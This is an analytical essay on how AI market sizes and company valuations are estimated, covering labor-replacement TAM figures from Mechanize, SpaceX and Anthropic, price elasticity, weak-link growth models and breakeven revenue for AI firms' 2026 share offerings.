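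Overconfident investors don't reliably direct that subsidy to useful projects. They also funded dozens of nearly identical disk-drive makers and fiber networks along the same routes, where one more entrant added little for customers. A crash can stop investors from funding good projects for years, as it did in Britain after the electric light boom of 1882. Cornell and Damodaran support their conclusion with examples but don't measure the costs and benefits.

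## How labor-replacement valuations of AI are built

The largest current market estimates are for AI, mostly because they are based on wages instead of spending on technology. A labor-replacement valuation adds up what employers pay for work that AI might do and treats the total as revenue that AI companies could earn. Uber used much the same method in 2019 when it counted the estimated value of nearly every car journey in the world as its market.

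### From wages to a market

The calculation begins with the total wages paid in a whole economy or in a few occupations. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers who earn an average of about $140,000 a year, or about $238 billion in total. The estimator then decides how much of their work AI could do. If they choose half, AI's market in American software development is about $119 billion a year. Adding other occupations, such as accountants, lawyers and customer service workers, and then other countries brings the total into the trillions.

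The estimator's choices can change the result severalfold. The wage bill may or may not include benefits and self-employment earnings. "Work AI could do" may mean work that today's models can do or work that future models might do. An estimator can also count whole occupations or only some of their tasks. If a lawyer spends 30 percent of her time reviewing documents, counting by occupation adds her whole salary to the total, while counting only document review adds 30 percent of it. Treating those wages as revenue also assumes that AI companies could charge as much as the workers earned.

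A software company normally estimates its market by multiplying the number of users by a price. If a coding tool costs $100 a month per developer, its American market is about $2 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the developers' wages. The employer still has to pay those wages because the tool only helps developers do their work.

Supporters of wage-based estimates reply that AI can do some jobs from start to finish. Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output." Recent sales give this argument some support. Even if 30 million developers worldwide each paid $100 a month for a subscription, sales would total only $36 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was selling at nearly twice that rate. It has many customers outside software, but a forecast based only on developers'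 subscriptions would have been much too low.

### All the wages in the world

The simplest version of the method adds up all workers' wages. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a start-up that aims to make possible "the full automation of the economy." They called its market potential "absurdly large," putting workers' total yearly pay at around $18 trillion in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

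The $18 trillion figure for the United States and the $60 trillion figure for the world come without an explanation of how they were calculated. American employers paid about $12 trillion in wages and salaries in 2024, or about $15 trillion with benefits, so the $18 trillion is probably an estimate of all income from work, including what the self-employed earn. The $60 trillion is about half of world GDP, which is close to the International Labour Organization's estimate of labor's share.

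Mechanize aims to automate all work, so its founders counted the pay of every occupation in their $60 trillion total. That includes nurses, farm workers and builders, although the company simulates office and computer work, and automating manual jobs would also require robots. The founders acknowledge that current AI models are unreliable and struggle with long tasks, and they do not say when the $60 trillion might become available.

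Mechanize sells training data and tests for AI models to AI developers, so the $60 trillion is also not the size of its own market. Even if those developers someday earned $60 trillion a year, they would buy only as much training material from Mechanize as they needed.

### SpaceX's $28.5 trillion

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and filed publicly in May to sell shares. It claimed to have found the largest "actionable" market in human history, worth $28.5 trillion a year. *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) breaks down this figure.

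| Part of the market | Yearly size |
|---|---|
| Space | $370 billion |
| Satellite broadband | $870 billion |
| Satellite mobile service | $740 billion |
| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion |
| AI consumer subscriptions | $760 billion |
| Digital advertising | $600 billion |
| Enterprise applications | $22.7 trillion |

SpaceX counts the last four rows, a total of $26.5 trillion, as its AI market. It says that it left out China and Russia.

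SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 41 outside sources for its market and industry data, including World Bank GDP figures and a study of AI's electricity needs by RAND, a research institute. The company adds that some of the data come from its own managers' estimates. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, by Cape Fear Advisors, quotes the prospectus's risk section on how SpaceX sized the AI market. The company started with forecasts of data center demand, then assumed how much of that capacity would run AI, how heavily customers would use it and what they would pay. This method suits a market for renting out computers, but it is hard to see how it could produce a figure for enterprise applications, which make up 80 percent of the total.

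Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, traces the $22.7 trillion to another of the 41 sources, a report by the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental group whose founders include Saudi Arabia. According to the newsletter, the report estimates the world's digital economy at about $22.7 trillion. That includes all activity that relies on digital technology or is made possible or greatly improved by it, such as telephone service, online shopping and digital banking. If the newsletter is right, SpaceX's largest number, for the AI applications market, includes online sales of goods such as refrigerators and doesn't measure wages or software spending.

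One reason to doubt this explanation is that the digital economy figure covers the whole world, while SpaceX says it excluded China and Russia. Either SpaceX reached $22.7 trillion in some other way or it did not apply the exclusion to its largest item. If the explanation is correct, SpaceX also counted some markets twice, because the digital economy already includes the broadband, mobile service and advertising that SpaceX lists separately.

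The $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure is easier to reconstruct. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that data centers will have 126.5 million AI chips in 2030 and will rent out each one for 7,008 hours a year, or 80 percent of the time, at $3.33 an hour:

126.5 million × 7,008 × $3.33 ≈ $2.95 trillion

The result is almost a quarter higher than SpaceX's figure, so the company must have used somewhat different numbers. Both estimates depend heavily on the rental price, which fell from about $8 an hour in early 2023 to $3.33 at the end of 2025. If the price halves again by 2030, the same chips will bring in half as much.

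SpaceX's case to investors rests partly on replacing labor, though it did not derive its largest figure from wages. The company is developing Macrohard, an AI system meant to run entire business processes on a computer. It also writes in its prospectus that the true value of human-level AI comes from making "limitless duplicates of human-like intelligence."

### Anthropic's reported figure and its filing

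According to Nolan's summary of the August 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, Anthropic was basing its planned figure of more than $30 trillion on all the work that AI models could do, not on a category such as business software. The summary doesn't give the occupations, wage data or target year that an outsider would need to check the figure. One way to reach $30 trillion is to accept Mechanize's $60 trillion and assume that AI could do half the world's work, measured by pay.

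The *Journal* described a plan, so its report is not evidence of what Anthropic later told investors. The company's public filing of October 26 contains much firmer information about what customers already buy. Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, reports from the filing that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay it $100,000 a year. Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1 percent of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter.

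An investor can estimate future sales from customers' revenue, without any wage data. The Fortune 500 companies have combined revenue of roughly $20 trillion a year. If they spent 1 percent of that on Anthropic's products, Anthropic would take in $200 billion, about what it reportedly hopes to sell each year by the end of the decade. The reported market of $30 trillion is about 1.5 times the 500 companies' combined revenue.

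### Why added output is not a market

Banks and consultancies, by contrast, usually estimate the extra output an economy could produce with AI. In 2025 Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI would raise labor productivity in rich countries by about 15 percent once businesses had fully adopted it. For the United States, that would be nearly $5 trillion a year at the economy's present size. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* (2025) put the American gain at about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030. The accounting firm PwC estimated in *Value in Motion* (2025) that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world economic growth over the decade to 2035, but only 1 point in its worst scenario.

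The McKinsey study also found that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of American working hours, which is the figure a labor-replacement valuation would use. Multiplying 57 percent by $15 trillion of pay and benefits gives a market of about $8.6 trillion, three times McKinsey's estimate of the gain. Much of the difference arises because McKinsey counted only what businesses might put to use by 2030.

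Even the $2.9 trillion is not revenue for AI companies. Suppose an accounting firm pays its staff $1 million a year for work that AI can do for $100,000. A labor-replacement valuation counts $1 million, while the AI company receives $100,000. The effect on GDP depends on what the accountants do next. If they find equally well-paid work, the economy gains about $900,000 of output a year, net of the cost of the AI. If they stay unemployed, it gains nothing, because clients get the same accounts as before. The $1 million the accountants lose is then divided between the AI company, which receives $100,000, and the firm's owners or clients, who gain $900,000.

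Forecasts of AI revenue are much lower than estimates of the value of the work AI might replace. Fortune (2026) reports that the consulting firm Bain warns AI companies will need $2 trillion of yearly revenue by 2030 to justify their spending on computing, and will fall $800 billion short. This implies revenue of about $1.2 trillion, less than 5 percent of what SpaceX claims as its AI market.

### The same wages, claimed several times

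The figures from Mechanize ($60 trillion), SpaceX ($26.5 trillion for AI) and Anthropic (a reported $30 trillion) overlap, so adding them is meaningless. The total would be $116.5 trillion, about as much as the whole world produces in a year. If a bank replaces a clerk who earns $40,000 with AI, it can keep that money or pay some of it to Anthropic or SpaceX, but it can't pay the full $40,000 to both.

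Any one of the figures could still be right. The overlap becomes a problem when investors price several companies as if each will win a large share of the same wages, an error known as the big market delusion.

AI companies also buy from one another, so even their actual revenues overlap. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX, and Fried reports that its payments could reach $3.1 billion a month. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays SpaceX $50 of that, the two companies together report $150 of revenue, although the law firm spent only $100.

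AI agents that buy services from other agents could add many more such payments. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, predicts that a "machine economy" of such agents will be worth trillions of dollars. It defines the market as any digital workflow "where cognition is worth paying for," which could include most office work. An estimate that added up every payment between agents could grow even if people and businesses spent no more.

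### What AI companies sell now

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters, an average increase of 89 percent a quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives almost the same figure for the third quarter of 2026, $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the previous quarter.

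At that rate Anthropic sells about $67 billion a year, so the reported $30 trillion market is roughly 450 times its revenue. If sales kept growing 45 percent a quarter, they would pass $30 trillion in a little over four years. This growth has to slow, as with the internet traffic that supposedly doubled every 100 days, and a forecast depends mainly on when it slows.

The AI market SpaceX claims is about 8,300 times the 2025 revenue of its AI division, which was $3.2 billion, including advertising on the social network X. The division lost $6.4 billion that year. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) estimated in July that the industry's two largest model developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were together selling at a rate of about $100 billion a year. That figure leaves out many other AI companies, but adding the chip makers and data center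 owners would count much of the same money again.

### A ceiling or an anchor

Companies can defend these market figures by saying that a total addressable market (TAM) is a ceiling, not a sales forecast. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's figure as a kind of mission statement and to build their own forecasts from the company's contracts, products and existing markets. Anthropic reportedly hopes for roughly $200 billion in yearly sales by the end of the decade, which is less than 1 percent of the $30 trillion TAM, so an investor could believe the sales target and ignore the TAM.

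A modest estimate of the total addressable market (TAM) can also mislead. When Amazon went public in 1997, its prospectus described a world book market of $90 billion. Amazon's sales have since grown to several times that amount because it expanded far beyond books. An investor who treated the book market as a limit on Amazon's sales would have missed one of the best investments of the period.

Critics think the large figures are meant to impress people who won't make their own forecasts. Ryan Cummings, a Stanford economist, called SpaceX's figure "farcical" in Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026). Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's figure "nonsense" and said it helps Wall Street and Silicon Valley take money from unwitting investors. Even Brunicki expects individual investors to be more likely to take such a figure at face value.

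Psychologists call the underlying effect anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 percent among people who saw the 10 and 45 percent among those who saw the 65, although the wheel's number had no bearing on the answer.

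One percent of a $30 trillion market is $300 billion a year, which is more than four times Anthropic's current sales and 50 percent more than the company reportedly hopes for by the end of the decade. A buyer who hears "$30 trillion" may still think it cautious to assume that Anthropic will win only 1 percent of the market. The critics have not shown that SpaceX's or Anthropic's figure led individual investors to pay more.

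American securities law offers some protection against exaggerated market claims. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against a small biotechnology company it had accused of misleading investors about its market potential and sales prospects. But Dorothy Lund, a law professor at Columbia University, told Axios that the SEC was very unlikely to challenge SpaceX's market estimate. SpaceX had also protected itself by telling investors in the prospectus not to give its market data "undue weight."

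## What the wage bill is worth once machines can do the work

If several AI companies can do the same work, competition pushes its price below the wages that a labor-replacement valuation counts and toward the companies' cost of providing it. Suppose an employer pays $100 in wages for a task that AI can do with $5 of computing, and competition sets the price at $7. If employers buy as much of the task as before, the AI companies' revenue is 7 percent of the old wages. A valuation that counts the full $100 repeats the alchemist fallacy.

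Employers would probably buy more of the task at $7, and how much more depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is a constant e, then

revenue ÷ old wages = 0.07 × (1 ÷ 0.07)^e = 0.07^(1 − e)

With e at 0.5, employers buy 3.8 times as much of the task and the sellers' revenue is 0.26 times the old wages. With e at 1.5, employers buy 54 times as much and revenue is 3.8 times the old wages. The wage bill could therefore overstate or understate the market by a factor of almost four.

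The elasticity surely differs from task to task. A company files one tax return a year however little it costs, but it might order far more software if software were cheap. Nobody has measured how employers respond to a price cut of 93 percent. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) provide the nearest evidence in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They studied sales on Microsoft's cloud service and on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. They used daily price differences between companies that host the same model and found an elasticity just above 1, which means a price cut leaves spending almost unchanged. Some of a cheaper host's new customers come from other hosts, so the elasticity for the whole market is probably lower in the short run. It could be higher in the long run, as people find new uses.

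### The case for a much larger economy

The semiconductor industry's quality-adjusted output grew enormously, but prices fell so fast that its share of GDP stayed modest. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, argue that AI may not follow this pattern. Better chips and free internet services helped people get things done, so people's time limited how much the economy could gain from them. AI could do the work itself, and companies can add computers much faster than a country can add workers.

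Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out how fast such an economy could grow. (Both later helped found the start-up Mechanize.) They use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 a year when they wrote, so a "digital worker" would need about $15,000 of hardware if AI software were as efficient as the brain. In their simplest model, the economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if

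cost of a digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 per worker, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have often saved about that much.

Growth is so fast because the machines quickly pay for themselves. A $15,000 machine that does the work of someone paid $60,000 a year earns back its cost in three months, and its owner can then buy more machines. But as owners add machines, the price of the work drops from $60,000 toward the yearly cost of running a machine, so output could explode while sellers earn only ordinary profits. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They saw about an even chance of widespread automation followed by growth this fast by the end of the century.

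*GATE* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, turns the argument into a model of the world economy. Investment pays for chips and for research on hardware and algorithms. Some of the computing power trains AI to do a larger share of tasks. The rest runs digital workers, who produce output alongside people, buildings and land, and part of that output pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that economic growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. For growth to exceed 30 percent a year, AI has to be able to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

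In the model, the best plan for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI, about a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho's explanation is that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. They don't take the numbers literally, and they call the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also ran a version in which investors are uncertain, developers capture only part of the value they create, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. In that version, growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

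For an investor, the larger problem is that GATE has no prices, wages or competing companies. A single planner chooses how much to invest to benefit all consumers, and counts every dollar of benefit, whoever receives it. The $25 trillion therefore does not show what AI companies could earn back.

Sellers would do better if computing stayed scarce. Suppose there are only enough chips to do a tenth of the $100 tasks. Employers then bid the price up to just under the wage, say $95. For each $100 of old wages, revenue is only $9.50, but the computing costs 50 cents, so profit is $9. The profit was $2 when the price was $7 and volume was unchanged. Most of the $9 would go to whoever owns the chips, which may not be the company that developed the model. Korinek and McKelvey think AI prices could stop falling, or even rise, once AI can replace workers broadly, because buyers would then compare its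 price with wages instead of last year's AI.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, presents three scenarios for the American economy in 2030 that account for scarce capital. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work at about 45 percent of its former cost, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group then earn about as much as they would have without AI (45 percent of 1.32 is 0.59, compared with 0.60), and the owners of capital receive the whole gain. At the economy's present size of about $30 trillion, that gain is about $10 trillion a year. Part of it goes to the owners of buildings and ordinary machines, because the model doesn't separate computers from other capital. In the modest scenario,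 GDP is only 1.6 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

A developer could also keep its prices high if its better models sped up its research and so widened its lead. Suppose one company's models are 20 percent better than a rival's, and the faster research lets them improve by 12 percent a month while the rival's improve by 10 percent. After a year, they are 49 percent better. There was no sign of a lead widening this way in the market up to late 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point that year. AI now does far more of the developers' research than it did then, so this record is weak evidence about the future.

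### Tasks that machines can't do

The main argument against a huge market is that the tasks AI can't do will limit the value of the tasks it can. In 1986 a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and better engines would not have saved it. Economists call such parts weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is a weak link, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

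The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one task can replace another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make the economy's output unlimited. If it is below 1, unlimited automation of some tasks raises GDP only to

GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where "share" is the part of GDP that now pays for those tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. If AI took over half of all paid work, which is about a third of GDP, and could do unlimited amounts of it, GDP would rise by only 19 percent. (They give 18 percent.) The sellers would earn nothing from this, because the automated work would be free. The formula probably understates the gain, since it holds the output of all other tasks fixed even though displaced workers could move to them.

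For a task that is a small part of the economy, σ is also roughly the price elasticity of demand, so it affects both how much the economy gains and how much the sellers earn. The table applies this relationship to the values of σ used in three models. The last column assumes that the price falls to 7 percent of the old wage and that the rest of the economy doesn't grow.

| Model | σ | GDP gain from unlimited automation of a third of GDP | Sellers' revenue as share of old wages |
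|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 19% | 16% |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | 50% | 26% |
| GATE | 0.61 | 87% | 35% |

Even GATE, the most optimistic of the three, has an elasticity below 1. The enormous growth it projects depends on AI taking over one task after another while the supply of computing multiplies. Much of the disagreement between optimists and skeptics is therefore about how soon AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

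Jones and Tonetti simulate economic growth under two rates of machine improvement. In American business since 1950, machines have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. If that gap persists, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

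In the long run, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, the owners' share rises to 100 percent. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, it falls toward zero, because the machines' work becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to the people who do the rest. A forecast of the owners' share could therefore be completely wrong even if it is right about 97 percent of tasks.

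These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a method they call "heroic." Charles Jones helped write the Anthropic institute's scenarios, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Experience with computers supports the weak-link view. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that "you and I are not 100 million times more productive." Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) reports that information technology's share of American output has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985. Jones also recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists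 than there were then, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

### Falling prices and open-weight models

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has fallen much faster than the cost of computing did. Korinek and McKelvey measured this decline using the price of the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level of test performance. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token fell by about 97 percent a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a finished answer fell by about 94 percent a year, or sixteenfold. At that rate, AI work that sells for $7 now would sell for 42 cents in a year. By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a calculation fell by about 47 percent a year after 1980.

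Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing still rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. If lower prices alone had caused that growth, the elasticity would be about 1.3. The true elasticity is probably lower, because the best models also improved and many people were just discovering AI.

Demirer and colleagues found that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about a thousand times cheaper, but the average price customers paid per token had hardly changed because many customers switched to better models. A developer that keeps releasing better models may therefore be able to hold its prices, while one that stops improving has to match the falling price of older models.

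Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put the most pressure on prices. Any company with suitable computers can sell access to one, and more than 20 companies host some of the popular models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30 percent. Nagle and Yue (2025) similarly found that closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens, at an average of six times the price of open ones. If those averages hold, closed models accounted for about 96 percent of spending.

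Both sets of findings rely heavily on OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 percent of the market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so customers who buy directly from a developer may be even slower to switch.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an early analysis of OpenRouter, found that apps commonly used several models at once. With more data, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of businesses using more than one model had risen from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those businesses still relied on a single model for over 90 percent of their use, which suggests they were mainly trying out the others. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet models mostly took customers from older versions, not from rivals.

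In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Damodaran expects the AI market to split into basic and premium tools. Basic tools would become a mass market in which prices fall and the companies with the lowest costs win. Premium tools would do highly paid work using a client's own data, which would make them harder to replace. Some of this split is already visible on OpenRouter, where programmers buy models close to the best available while people who want translation or role-play use much weaker ones. Damodaran assumes an after-tax operating margin of 30 percent for Anthropic, as a premium seller, and 20 percent for the industry as a whole.

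Margins on serving customers have so far been modest. Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI companies charge customers 1.5 times the computing cost of serving them, close to the 1.4 times in the $7 example. On that assumption, American AI services took in about $164 billion in 2025. The industry used $219 billion of computing that year, half of it to develop new models. By July 2026, Brookhart and colleagues were forecasting a quarterly profit of more than $1 billion at Anthropic.

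Sellers may also be able to charge more than their present margins suggest. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* argues that developers' simple price per token, with no subscription fees or volume discounts, suggests they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. A company seeking more profit now would set its prices to collect more from the customers who value its models most.

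### Adoption and revenue

AI is spreading faster than personal computers and the internet did at comparable stages, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, but a business can start using AI over its existing internet connection. Reorganizing its work around AI may take much longer.

Most American businesses still don't use AI. Korinek and colleagues cite Census Bureau figures for late 2025, when 18 percent of businesses used it. Those businesses employed 32 percent of workers, since large companies are more likely to use AI. By December 2026, the Bureau put the share of businesses using AI at about a quarter.

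AI revenue has grown much faster than the share of businesses using AI. Anthropic's sales rose by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than that share had risen in about a year. Much of the growth in sales must therefore have come from customers who used AI more heavily or switched to Anthropic. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year.

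There is still a lot of work left to automate. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios by assuming that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks that made up 14 percent of American work, and that workers and employers used it for a tenth of those, or about 1.4 percent of all work. At $15 trillion a year in pay and benefits, people would earn about $210 billion a year for that share. Jones expects the largest gains to come late, because growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Fast adoption brings the sellers' revenue forward, but we can't predict from it what price they will be able to charge.

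### What the sellers could keep

Elasticity, competition and the supply of computing determine the sellers' share. The table uses the earlier example of a $100 task that AI can do with $5 of computing. Gross profit is revenue minus the cost of computing, before research and other expenses. The last column shows gross profit as a share of the total gain, which also includes consumer surplus.

| Situation | Price | Volume (old = 1) | Revenue | Gross profit | Sellers' share of gain |
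|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, unchanged volume | $7 | 1 | $7 | $2 | 2% |
| Competition, e = 0.5 | $7 | 3.8 | $26 | $8 | 5% |
| Competition, e = 1.5 | $7 | 54 | $378 | $108 | 16% |
| One seller, e = 0.5 | $95 | 1.03 | $97 | $92 | 95% |
| One seller, e = 1.5 | $15 | 17 | $258 | $172 | 35% |
| Chips for a tenth of the work | $95 | 0.1 | $9.50 | $9 | 95% |

A seller without rivals sets its price according to the elasticity of demand, e. If e is below 1, raising the price increases profit until human workers become cheaper, so the seller charges just under the wage. Its revenue is then close to the old wage bill, which is the assumption behind a labor-replacement valuation. If e is 1.5, the most profitable price is e ÷ (e − 1) = 3 times the cost, or $15. At that price the seller sells 17 times the old amount of work and earns far more than the old wage bill.

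Competition hurts sellers most when demand is weak. It cuts their gross profit from $92 to $8 when e is 0.5, but only from $172 to $108 when e is 1.5. So an investor who expects many rivals needs to expect a lot of new demand as well, while one who expects a single winner can profit even if people buy no more of the work than before.

With unchanged volume and competition, the sellers' 2 percent matches Nordhaus's estimate for innovators in general, but this is a coincidence because the numbers in this example are invented. Real AI companies probably fall between the rows. Their modest margins suggest that rivals already limit what they can charge, but customers who pay several times as much for a closed model evidently don't see an open one as the same product.

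## How much AI investment the estimates can justify

Two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued the company at about $2.2 trillion. Whether that is too much depends on sales years away, but investors can calculate the breakeven revenue, which is the sales that would give buyers at today's price their required return.

### What a $2 trillion price requires

Suppose a company is worth $2 trillion and its shareholders want 10 percent a year for ten years. It pays no dividends and issues no new shares. After ten years it keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit after tax, and buyers value it at 20 times that profit. Then

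breakeven revenue = price × (1 + r)^T ÷ (multiple × margin) = $2 trillion × 1.1^10 ÷ (20 × 0.20) ≈ $1.3 trillion

The $2 trillion has to grow to $5.19 trillion. At a valuation of 20 times profit, that requires $259 billion of profit a year. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, sales of $1.3 trillion in 2036 will be worth about $965 billion in today's money. Amazon and Walmart, which have the highest sales of any companies, each took in a little over $700 billion in their latest full year.

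The table shows how the answer changes with the margin and with how long the company takes to reach its mature size.

| Years until mature | 10% margin | 20% margin | 30% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.6 trillion | $0.8 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| 10 | $2.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| 15 | $4.2 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

Each five-year delay raises the required sales by 61 percent. The company needs $1.7 trillion of sales if buyers in 2036 pay only 15 times profit, and almost $1.6 trillion if it increases its share count by 2 percent a year to pay staff or raise money.

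If Anthropic's reported market of more than $30 trillion is right, $1.3 trillion is only about 4 percent of it. But if competition pushes the price of a task from $100 in wages down to $7 and employers buy no more of it, then to bring in $1.3 trillion, AI has to take over work that now pays $18.5 trillion a year, which is more than all the pay and benefits in the United States. If employers buy more as the price falls, with a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, $4.9 trillion of work is enough.

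### The share offerings

Anthropic priced its offering at $83 a share on November 18 and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX set in June. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on November 30 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On December 3 they traded at around $120.

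Published market values for that day disagree by more than $600 billion. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion, while 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion. The forecasting company FutureSearch attributes such conflicts to the share count. Lower figures count only existing shares, about 13 billion, while higher figures also include shares the company may still have to issue, such as awards to employees, for a total of about 18 billion. The higher figure is the right one for a buyer, because the future shareholders will have a claim on the same profits. At $120 a share, the higher count gives a market value of about $2.16 trillion.

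OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June, when investors valued it at $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. It has since delayed the offering to the first half of 2027. Meanwhile, it wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

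On the same assumptions as before, Anthropic and OpenAI together need about $2.2 trillion of sales in 2036. Adding SpaceX, whose market value had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by the day Anthropic listed, brings the total to about $3.5 trillion, though part of SpaceX's sales would come from rockets and satellites. Bain's warning about computing costs implies that all AI companies will have combined revenue of about $1.2 trillion in 2030. All three valuations can be right only if AI sales keep growing quickly long after that and few other companies share in them.

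### Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic

Damodaran valued Anthropic two days after it published its prospectus on October 26. He compared the job to reading a gifted kindergartner's report card and deciding how much to put into a college fund. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a Chinese report on the valuation, gives his result as $1.48 trillion, along with the main inputs:

| Input | Damodaran's assumption |
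|---|---|
| Revenue in 2036 | about $1 trillion |
| Range for that revenue | $200 billion to $1.5 trillion |
| Operating margin | 27.5% |
| Added sales per dollar of new capital | $3 |
| Cost of capital | 9.74% |

After 25 percent tax, this margin leaves about 21 percent of revenue as profit, close to the 20 percent in the breakeven example. His estimate equals about $82 a share, and three weeks later Anthropic sold its shares at $83.

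At $120, the shares cost almost 50 percent more than his estimate. If the company's value rises in proportion to its revenue, sales would have to reach about $1.46 trillion in 2036 to justify that price, so buyers are now paying for close to his best case. By the same rough rule, the company would be worth about $300 billion in his worst case, 86 percent less than its December price.

The valuation also depends on how much capital Anthropic needs to increase its sales. If each dollar invested supports three dollars of yearly sales, adding $930 billion of yearly sales requires about $310 billion of capital. If each dollar supports only one dollar of sales, Anthropic would need another $620 billion, and spending that evenly over ten years would reduce the valuation by roughly a quarter. Anthropic avoids much of this investment by renting computers, but the rent reduces its margin.

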